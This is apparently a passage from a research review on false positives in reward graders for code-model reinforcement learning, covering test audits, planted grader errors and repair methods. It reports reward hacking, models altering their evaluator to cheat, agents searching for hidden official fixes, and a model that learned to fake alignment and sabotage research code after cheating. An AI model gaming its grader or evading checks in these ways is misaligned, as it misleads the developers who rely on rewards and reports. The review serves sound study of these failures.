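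The untrained models also made the same mistakes. Zhang compared 11 persistent errors among only the programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. For nine of the errors, or seven under a different way of averaging, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained ones did. The policy also did not converge on a single faulty program. For the most common persistent error, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate exploitation.

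GRPO gives only a limited incentive to favor wrong programs that pass the tests. Suppose that three programs in a group of eight pass, two of them correct and the third the faulty search that starts from 0. All three receive an advantage of +1.29, so the update does not favor the faulty program over the correct ones. If only the faulty program passes, it receives +2.65 and the correct approach is not reinforced. In the main experiment, every passing program was a false positive in 11.9% of the groups where at least one passed. Training therefore did encourage wrong programs somewhat, but the effect was too small to detect.

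The evidence for selection is good within these limits, but wrong programs that pass can become more common even when their share of all passing programs stays steady. This happens if training makes correct programs more common at the same rate. By one estimate, wrong programs that pass did become more common in the longer Llama runs, mainly early in training.

Systematic errors can do more damage in other settings. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which the effects of planted false positives ranged from a plateau at poor performance to collapse.

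Selection makes the errors visible before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged 77 tasks on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Eighteen tasks accounted for about half of all false positives, so a team could start by repairing those.

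### Stronger tests for repository tasks

Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of the 512 audited SWE-Gym tasks, left the other tasks unchanged, and trained Qwen3.5-9B again. The new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample of patches that had passed during training. About half of the wrong patches were on tasks with no new tests.

Each of the three new runs used the same task order as one of the earlier runs on audited tasks. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved in one attempt.

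| Run | Verified, audited tests | Verified, with added tests | Pro, audited tests | Pro, with added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 57.4 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 54.9 |
| 3 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 62.6 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The average difference was −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, before rounding, and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro. The gain on Pro comes entirely from the third run, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that they detected no change.

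The policy barely changed on the training tasks either. Its reward on the 143 tasks with new tests was about 13 points lower than in the earlier runs, probably because the new tests were harder to pass rather than because it was learning less. When the researchers applied the new tests to patches from two of the earlier runs, the reward for those patches fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. The policy trained on the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than policies that had never encountered them.

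In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues had a language model write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 repository tasks. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), such a patch earned full reward. One of these tasks was to fix how Pillow, an image library, inverts black-and-white images. The deciding test called the inversion function but never checked its result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

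Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of them, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones, keeping the issues and code identical. After 200 updates, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a 483-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in its first 350 updates, and it scored lower at every point where they compared the two.

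This result is direct evidence that loose tests can hold a policy back, but it comes from one run per arm and doesn't show which wrong patches were responsible. Liu and colleagues checked that the strengthened tests accepted the reference fix and rejected the original code. They checked whether the tests also rejected a specific wrong patch on only 20 tasks, after producing the tests used in training.

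### Why do the results disagree?

The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Leaky suite | SWE-Gym audit | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.5B | 9B | 4B |
| Training tasks | 250 short functions | 512 repository tasks | 4,889 repository tasks |
| Tasks with new tests | All | 28% | All |
| Length of training | 400 updates | 80 updates | At least 350 updates |
| Runs per arm | 5 | 3 | 1 |
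| Held-out gain from stronger tests | 0.2 points | −0.1 and 1.1 points | At least 3.6 points at update 200 |

Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the gains from stronger tests neither rose nor fell consistently with size. The 9B model gained no more than the 4B model, and the 1.5B model didn't gain the most. Size may still matter in combination with another factor, such as task difficulty.

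Weak held-out tests don't fully explain the small or undetectable effects either. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that 19.78% of the patches previously counted as solving a benchmark's issues are wrong, so a policy that stopped writing such patches might not score any higher. But Liu and colleagues found their gain on SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks on which Zhang and colleagues found no detectable change. The leaky-suite study used the stricter tests for its held-out tasks and still found almost no gap. In SWE-Gym, results on the new training tests also changed little, which shows that there was little improvement for the benchmarks to detect.

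Training length is a more plausible explanation. If the Arctic-SWE comparison used the same batches of 128 rollouts as that project's main runs, update 200 came after at least 25,600 rollouts, whereas the SWE-Gym runs stopped at 10,240. The benefit of the audit appeared only in the second half of those runs, and the effect of accepting wrong patches may take longer to appear. But the leaky-suite runs produced no clear gap in 400 updates, so longer training alone is not enough to produce one, at least for small models and short programs.

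The simplest explanation for the difference between the two repository experiments is the share of tasks whose tests were strengthened. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks where they had already found a wrong patch that passed, and they strengthened the tests on every one. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests on 28% of their tasks. If the gain were proportional to that share, the 3.6 points that Liu and colleagues gained would shrink to about one point for Zhang and colleagues, which could easily go undetected in three runs. The two results may therefore be compatible. The leaky-suite study replaced the tests on every task, but so few of its rewarded programs contained real bugs that better tests may have had little harm to remove there too.

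Chance could account for some of the Arctic-SWE gain. The SWE-Gym runs show that a single pair can be misleading. On SWE-bench Pro, the added tests appeared to lower the score by 1.8 points in the first pair and raise it by 5.1 in the third. On SWE-bench Verified, the differences ranged only from −0.8 to 1.0, so a gap of 3.6 points would be unusual there. Liu and colleagues describe differences of 1.3 and 2.2 points between other training setups as close to the noise level. The Arctic-SWE gain is probably more than noise, but its size is uncertain.

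Another possible cause is Liu and colleagues' rule of dropping a task once all eight patches in a group pass. Suppose two of the eight patches are wrong. Loose tests accept all eight, so the group provides no training signal and the rule drops the task. Stronger tests reject the two wrong patches, which keeps the task in use. The six correct patches then get an advantage of +0.25 and the two wrong ones −0.75, since Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation.

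By update 250, the run with the original tests had dropped 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the run with stronger tests. Neither of the other experiments removed tasks in this way. Some of the gain may come from keeping useful tasks in training longer. If so, stronger tests would help less in a system that never drops tasks. Repeating the comparison with every task kept in training would show how much of the gain remains without this effect.

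## When does a model learn to exploit its grader?

A model exploits its grader when it learns to earn reward through the grader's mistakes instead of by solving the task. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*. A model that exploits a mistake triggers it more often as training goes on. The ordinary bugs in Zhang's leaky-suite study don't count as reward hacking, because their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow.

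Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This depends on the policy as well as the grader. How widely the trigger works also matters, because exploiting a gap in one task's tests earns reward only on that task, while a phrase that makes a judge approve anything earns reward on all of them.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

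In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted known errors in a grader and watched what two models learned. They used arithmetic problems, such as adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, because a program can check every answer exactly, which let them track true accuracy alongside the reward. Each training step used 64 problems with four answers to each.

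Some of the errors were random, like those in Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, so a policy couldn't learn to trigger them. Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as a word or format, which a policy can learn to produce or avoid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
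| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common math notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed training, although OLMo still finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. When the grader rejected a particular notation, the models stopped using it and scored almost as well. The large drops in performance all came from systematic false positives. With the 10% tolerance, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all rewards were equal and learning stalled.

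The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of otherwise normal working and usually still got the sum right, while one rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run and then made up the output.

### Which triggers do the most damage?

Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* to measure how closely it is linked to correct answers. They compute each answer's advantage with the error-free grader, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. In the eight-program example, each correct program has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. A phrase that appears in two correct programs and one wrong one therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.60, and a phrase found only in wrong programs has one of −0.77.

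They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time rewarding any answer that contained a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four of these runs and adds the product of the two measures.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
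| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |

A common phrase linked to wrong answers eventually led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase, similarly linked to wrong answers, did no harm because correct answers earned reward more often than the phrase did and replaced it. Phrases linked to correct answers became more common even when they started out fairly rare, and accuracy then stopped improving.

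Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the damage depends on conditional advantage times initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them, and in these four runs, ranking the phrases by the product doesn't rank them by damage. The phrase with a product of −0.008 was harmless, while phrases with larger and smaller products both lowered accuracy.

Under the update rule that Rad and colleagues analyze, a habit starts to spread at a rate proportional to its frequency times its average advantage. That advantage is calculated from the scores of the faulty grader, which rewards the trigger. Conditional advantage uses the error-free grader instead, so it helps predict what happens to accuracy once the habit has spread.

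The distinction also helps explain what happened when the grader rewarded a trigger only some of the time. When it rewarded half of the wrong answers containing "python", the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader. The reward rate doesn't affect conditional advantage, but it does affect how the trigger compares with honest attempts. A wrong answer containing "python" received an average reward of 0.5. That was more than a typical answer received at the start, when about 20% were correct, but less than honest attempts received once accuracy passed 50%. When the grader rewarded 80% of wrong answers containing "python", Qwen began to collapse, started to recover after about step 100 and finished below its usual accuracy.

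The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error did not harm it. But it did worse than the other models when the grader accepted near misses, and it collapsed at most of the thresholds that Egashira and colleagues tried. They suggest that the model could already write nearly correct answers, so rewarding those answers did not push it to improve.

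Using a perfect grader at every tenth step largely prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

These experiments isolate the effect of each error well, and the main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the errors were artificial and the tasks did not involve programming. Exploiting a test suite usually takes a more specific strategy, because a single word rarely passes the tests.

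### Exploits in code training

Such strategies do appear when models learn to write GPU kernels, small programs that run heavy calculations on graphics processors. In *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model has to rewrite an operation from the PyTorch library in Triton, a language for writing kernels. The tests compare the program's output with PyTorch's, so a program can pass by including a kernel that does nothing useful and handing the real calculation back to PyTorch.

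To catch such programs, Woo and colleagues added a functionality check that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, with and without this check. Each task involves one operation or a combination of several.

| Model | One operation, without check | With check | Several operations, without check | With check |
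|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no Triton training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |

AutoTriton, which learned partly from rewards for correct output and valid syntax, appeared to solve 94% of the harder tasks but actually solved 1%. Woo and colleagues found that AutoTriton wrote more programs that only appeared to solve the task than its starting model did. They found a similar increase in KernelLLM, which learned only by imitating examples, so a model can learn this shortcut without rewards.

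Rewarding only programs that passed the functionality check gave TritonRL a much smaller gap between its two scores on single operations. On the harder tasks, the gap was 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning. The training used only single operations, so the check may have kept the shortcut from spreading without removing it from the harder tasks.

Exploitation can also start very early. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write probabilistic programs, which describe how a set of data might have arisen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the data. The probabilities of all possible datasets should add up to 1, but the programming language let a program add an arbitrary bonus to its own score.

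The data consisted of three values, each 0 or 1, so there were only eight possible datasets and the researchers could estimate their total probability directly. They checked a small sample of programs every five steps. In each training run, one of the eight programs checked at step 5 had a total too far from 1. Untrained models had produced exploits in fewer than 1% of programs. Some of the added bonuses had innocent names, such as "regularisation".

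Exploits were still uncommon when the runs ended, after 28 and 29 steps. The feature that adds a bonus appeared in about 4% of valid programs, and only 106 of 34,564 valid programs (0.3%) scored higher than was possible without exploiting the grader. The prompt listed the feature among those the model was allowed to use, which probably made it easier to find.

A policy can exploit its grader more directly if it can change the grading program. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), two of eight models learned to change the program through reinforcement learning alone. In another trial, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

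Gupta and Joshi also describe work by Wu and Tang (2026) in which models tried to alter the evaluator, failed, and went back to honest attempts, but later succeeded in altering it. This happened most readily when honest work earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

The table collects the points in training at which exploitation appeared. The last three rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

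| What the policy exploited | When | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a probabilistic program | By step 5 | About 4% of valid programs used the feature |
| Tolerance for near misses in arithmetic | By about step 50 | Grader accepted nearly all wrong answers |
| Evaluator it could alter, after examples of cheating | Within 100 steps | Two of six models |
| Yes-or-no judge in mathematics | Within about 170 steps | Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers |
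| Logic checker that tested only final labels | From about step 250 | Reward rose while real performance stalled |

A step means 800 programs in the first row and 256 answers in the second, so the step counts can't be used to compare speeds. The table shows that a run can look normal for hundreds of steps before an exploit becomes common.

### Frontier models that search for the answer

Large models trained as coding agents have more ways to avoid the intended work. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave frontier models repository problems they had not seen, in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, and some also searched the rest of the system for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some models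 went much further than others.

Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answer was available. That is plausible, because searching for the fix would have earned full reward there. But the experiment tested models after training, so it can't show where the habit came from. Models could also have picked it up from the code and discussions of human programmers, who also look for an existing fix before writing their own. The search isn't clearly cheating unless the instructions rule it out.

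### Does training select old habits or teach new ones?

Reinforcement fine-tuning may select for exploitation, making it more common in a model that already exploited its grader occasionally. Or it may teach the model a strategy it didn't have before.

There is strong evidence that exploits first appear through selection, meaning that training reinforces exploits the model already writes. The model that never wrote "python" never exploited that error, and Qwen3-8B already handed calculations back to PyTorch before training. Karwowski and colleagues' policy had written about 4,000 programs by step 5. Even if only 0.5% of them contained an exploit, training would have had 20 examples to reinforce.

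Selection of existing habits explains less of what happens next. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the models' early attempts to cheat failed and later ones worked, which suggests that the models got better at it. When Egashira and colleagues' grader rejected answers in English, OLMo got around it by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector. OLMo is unlikely to have already had this habit, although it may have first done it by chance.

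*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to suggest that reasoning about how to get reward can dominate after training on sufficiently diverse tasks, even if it starts out rare. A comment on the post adds that some motivations may win because they help a model improve faster, even if they earn little reward at first. A toy model can't show how often this happens in practice.

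*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents trait selection decomposition, a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, worked on the method with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. For an exploit, it could show how much of the growth was caused by the reward. It would not by itself show how the model first acquired the habit.

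If training only selects exploits the model already writes, auditing the untrained model's programs, as Zhang did, should reveal most of them in advance. If training also teaches the model to exploit the grader, the team has to keep inspecting rewarded programs throughout the run. The evidence supports doing both, since the first exploits usually seem to come from the model's existing habits but later ones may be more skillful.

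### Can cheating on code spread to other behavior?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code.

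Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehavior largely disappeared.

This suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets cheating, not only on which programs earn reward. If so, an accidental bug that passes weak tests should be much less dangerous than a deliberate attack on the evaluator, even though both are false positives. The experiment didn't compare the two. The model was also given descriptions of the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same thing would happen without them.

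Later work has looked for ways to keep models from learning to cheat. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. Their method, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, still trains on the rollouts that a detector flags but confines the resulting updates to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This prevented cheating in their experiments, including some that the detectors couldn't catch, while the models still learned the intended tasks. They tested it only on small models with simple detectors.

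### Is a wider accepted set riskier?

Adding correct programs to the accepted set can't create an exploit, because a policy that produces those programs has solved the task. It may also weaken the reinforcement of existing exploits. Suppose a group of eight contains three correct programs, one exploit that the grader accepts and four wrong programs that it rejects. If the grader accepts only one of the correct programs, the exploit's advantage is +1.73 and the two rejected correct programs get −0.58. If it accepts all three, the exploit and the correct programs all get +1.00.

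If a grader rejects every correct program, as overly strict repository tests sometimes do, a model can earn reward only by exploiting the grader. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that cheating returns most readily when honest solutions rarely earn reward. However, no published experiment appears to have varied how many correct programs a grader accepts and counted the resulting exploits.

The risk that a model learns to exploit its grader depends more on how easily the model can find wrong programs that the grader accepts than on how many such programs there are. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted answers slightly above or below the true one with a grader that accepted near misses on only one side. The second grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low. By contrast,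 a grader that accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths usually did little more than slow training, because the models had difficulty producing answers in that range.

Blocking easy exploits can also rule out legitimate programs that use the same features. Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted version of Stan, a language for probabilistic programs, that blocks the features their model had exploited. Of 1,163 existing Stan models written by people, 62% would work in the restricted language with at most mechanical changes. The researchers estimate that adding a built-in feature for mixtures and replacing some of the Stan models' starting assumptions would raise this to 79.5%.

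## Can a grader accept every correct solution and reject the wrong ones?

Adding tests carries the same risk as blocking language features, because a test written to catch wrong programs may also reject correct ones. The system in *SWE-ABS*, which rejected about a fifth of previously accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, had two safeguards against rejecting correct patches. A language model checked the new tests and rewrote any that depended on details of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message. The system also wrote patches that at least two of three models judged equivalent to the reference, and loosened any new test that rejected one of these patches.

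Even so, when the system's developers inspected all 500 tasks, they found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of them. They corrected those tests before calculating their main result of 2,184 rejected patches out of 11,041. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the count to 1,683. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose new tests were unfair at first, and the reliability of those rejections depends on the corrections.

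Tests without such safeguards can be much worse. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would block known wrong patches, but 61.9% of the tests rejected the reference patch. If a task included one of those faulty tests and required patches to pass every test, even the developers' own fix would receive no reward.

Running each new test on the reference patch catches this fault, but the test must also reject the wrong patch. Rajan first let a language model decide whether each test did. Rajan could check 42 of the model's approvals by running the tests, and 16 were wrong, even though all of these tests had already passed on the reference. The model reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. When Rajan required each test to pass on the reference and fail on the wrong patch, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training collection.

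That standard still uses only one correct patch. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn against treating every difference from the reference as an error. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in syntax from the developers' patches.

A difference in behavior can be just as hard to judge. In an example from *SWE-ABS*, patches for a Django issue must pass a database password to another program in a new way. A new test supplies a non-text password, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The test is defensible because the other program requires text, but someone still has to decide whether resolving the issue includes handling such passwords.

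### Testing with correct and incorrect patches

For Arctic-SWE, Liu and colleagues tested graders in both directions. They started with 21,099 repository tasks and kept the 17,861 whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B then examined each task with access to the issue, the tests, the reference fix and a working copy of the project. It answered three questions in order:

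1. Does the reference fix resolve the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests require?

To test the grader, the agent writes both wrong and correct patches and runs them through the grader that computes the training reward. The tests are too loose if a plausible but wrong patch, such as one that fixes only the reported example, earns full reward, and too strict if a correct patch that differs from the reference solution earns nothing.

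One task comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing hardware. The issue is a request to rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python 3.11 did. Twenty tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix, so the task goes to the agent, which judges that the fix resolves the issue. The agent then writes a one-line patch that makes `EnumType` a second name for the old class without renaming the class itself. This patch passes all 20 tests and earns a reward of 1. An actual rename also earns 1, so there is no sign that the tests are too strict. The verdict is "too loose", and the audit stops before the third question.

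That verdict depends on what counts as wrong. Anyone who imports `EnumType` gets a working class under either patch, and some maintainers might accept the second name. Running the patches shows which ones earn a reward, but the judgment of correctness still comes from a language model. Liu and colleagues also relied on the agent's reports of these trials and did not rerun them.

A task from Azure's Linux agent has the opposite fault. The Linux agent's help text omits an option, and the auditing agent's patch adds it. But the test requires the function that prints the help text to also return it, so the patch scores 0.

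| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, issue unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept, issue rewritten | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Tests too loose | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests too strict | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference fix inadequate | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other | 56 | 0.3% |

The audit kept 7,500 tasks, or 42%. It probably undercounted loose test suites, since the agent may have failed to find a wrong patch that would pass.

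Making an issue agree with its tests doesn't prevent the tests from being loose. For Scale-SWE, one of the three collections, a model wrote each issue from the tests so that the two would agree. Among the tasks that Liu and colleagues kept, those from Scale-SWE had the smallest share of rewritten issues, at 11.8%. But Scale-SWE also had the largest share of loose tests, at 35.5%, compared with 21.8% in SWE-rebench.

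### Changing the tests, the issue or the dataset

When the tests and the issue disagree, a team can change the tests, state the missing requirement in the issue, or drop the task, and Liu and colleagues used all three approaches.

| Repair | Yield | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen loose tests | 4,909 of 5,351 test suites | About 30 model turns per task |
| State the missing requirement | 1,233 of 1,235 issues | One rewrite during the audit |
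| Drop the task | 7,500 tasks kept | 10,361 tasks lost |

When an audit finds that tests check an unstated requirement, the easiest repair is to state it. In one issue for Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, the program must keep existing files when a user's script fails. The tests also require this when the template itself fails. A patch that handled only the stated case passed one of three tests and received no reward, so the agent added the missing case to the issue. The tests accept the same patches as before, but the issue given to the model now covers both cases.

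This repair is unsuitable when a test requires a particular implementation. Adding "the function must return its text" to the Azure issue would make the test fair, but the task would then be to copy the developers' design instead of fixing a bug. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped such tasks. No second model reviewed the issues they did rewrite.

Strengthening tests recovers many more tasks, and *SWE-ABS* reports a cost of $4.98 per strengthened task. However, the only correct patch Liu and colleagues ran on each new suite was the reference, so their 91.7% yield doesn't measure how many suites accept other correct patches.

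Repairing tasks by hand is slower and still leaves some that accept wrong patches. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks from the repaired version and succeeded on 23.

Dropping tasks avoids these risks but shrinks the dataset. Liu and colleagues trained one model on the 7,500 tasks they kept and another on 7,500 tasks that were mostly rejects. The first model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five comparison points. The gain over unfiltered data is probably smaller, because rejected tasks made up about 91% of the second set but 58% of the tasks the agent audited.

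None of these repairs made a test suite accept more programs. Liu and colleagues dropped all 3,143 tasks with overly strict tests. Loosening those tests would have meant deciding which requirements to remove and then checking that wrong patches still failed.

### How often do new tests judge every patch correctly?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured both kinds of error on a much larger set of patches. They had coding agents write tests for 619 repository issues, then ran the tests on 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones. Their *joint validation rate* is the share of issues for which a test suite does all of the following:

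- fails on the original code and passes on the reference patch;
- accepts every correct patch;
- rejects every wrong patch.

The table shows four of the models. "Reference" is the share of issues on which the tests met the first condition.

| Model | Reference | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
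| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

Even among the GPT-5.6 Sol suites that met the first condition, fewer than one in six judged every patch correctly.

The joint rate is strict because each issue has about 133 patches and one mistake means failure. If a test suite judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 133 right only about 7% of the time. Youden's J may be more informative for training. It is at least 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reverses their order by joint rate, although the difference between their joint rates was not statistically significant.

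The benchmark also takes its labels from the projects' official tests, which have faults. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with visibly poor tests, but some disagreements between the official and new tests remain hard to judge. For example, one issue in Caddy, a web server, concerns a setting that lists network addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored the order of the addresses and required an error for an empty list. The issue specifies neither behavior. Some of the errors counted against the new tests may therefore come from reasonable readings of the issue.

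### Attacking a checker from both sides

Contest problems are easier to grade because their statements are more precise and a known correct program can supply an output for any new input. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses these advantages to repair checkers before adding new test inputs. In a *deception attack*, a language model writes a wrong output that looks valid, to test whether the checker accepts it. In a *rejection attack*, it writes a valid output that an overly rigid checker might reject. If either attack succeeds, the system rewrites the checker.

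A mistake in the supposedly valid output could make the checker worse, so the system uses small inputs, has the model work out the answer step by step, and has a second model review it. People had to help on fewer than 5% of problems, mainly where checking an answer required a difficult algorithm.

The system then generates inputs designed to make particular wrong submissions fail. The table shows the cumulative effect of each step on 1,000 problems that need a checker. The validator is a program that removes test inputs that violate a problem's rules.

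| Version | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 95.3% | 82.2% | 0.78 |
| With better validator | 95.5% | 82.1% | 0.78 |
| Also with better checker | 96.6% | 84.0% | 0.81 |
| Also with targeted inputs | 96.4% | 96.1% | 0.92 |

The better checker improved both measures, so accepting more correct programs doesn't always mean accepting more wrong ones. Adding the targeted inputs removed three-quarters of the remaining false positives and raised the share of correct programs rejected by only 0.2 percentage points. Shi and colleagues argue that the newly rejected programs contain hidden bugs.

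The gain may be smaller on wrong programs that the attacks did not target. The rates also depend on the test conditions. Zhou and colleagues found that CodeContests+ rejected 31.6% of correct programs. Shi and colleagues, who used only C++ submissions and copied Codeforces' compiler setup, found that it rejected 4.7%.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

A team that can't repair its grader can try to correct the rewards instead. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods by Cai and colleagues that use estimates of the grader's error rates. If b is again the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts, the *backward correction* replaces each reward r with

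corrected reward = (r − b) / J

If the grader rejects 30% of correct programs and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. An accepted program then gets a reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct programs average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, as with a perfect grader. The *forward correction* adjusts the updates instead of the rewards.

With standard GRPO, the backward correction has no effect if the same error rates apply to the whole group. It shifts and scales every reward in the group equally, so the advantages don't change. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies a task's updates by 1/J. This can help when graders are less accurate on some tasks than on others, because it restores the weight of tasks with a weak signal.

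Like the theory about J, both methods assume that errors depend only on whether a program is correct. An exploit violates this assumption. If the policy discovers a wrong program that always passes, that program gets a corrected reward of 1.5 every time, while correct programs still average 1. The estimate of b came from wrong programs that the policy wrote earlier, so it doesn't account for the new one. A correct program in a style that the tests always reject gets −0.17, less than the average wrong program. Neither method has been tried against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.

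A grader's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. With a 17% rejection rate, J is positive only if the judge accepts more than 83% of correct answers.

### Can a fixed grader stay reliable?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no single reward can keep working as a coding model improves. People often can't state all their requirements until they see a solution that violates one, so any grader only approximates what they want. Reward hacking during training then widens the gap between what the grader rewards and what people want.

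The team wants a reward to be cheap at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit, and argues that most existing graders meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they check little of what the user intended. Model judges capture more of the intent but are easier to fool, and expert review costs too much. The team concludes that developers must combine several graders and keep updating them.

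To test this on repository tasks, the team trained a Qwen model with and without a monitor that read each rollout and penalized shortcuts, such as looking up the original pull request. A reviewing agent regularly searched new rollouts for shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks but used flagged shortcuts on 28.6% of all tasks. The monitored model passed on 61.1% and used flagged shortcuts on 0.6%. Passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. Because the same monitor guided training and measured the result, some of the gain could reflect shortcuts it missed.

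A patch copied from the official fix is also correct, so a grader that checks only the final patch can't reject it without also rejecting correct patches the model wrote itself. The grader needs information about how the model found the patch, and stricter tests would not help.

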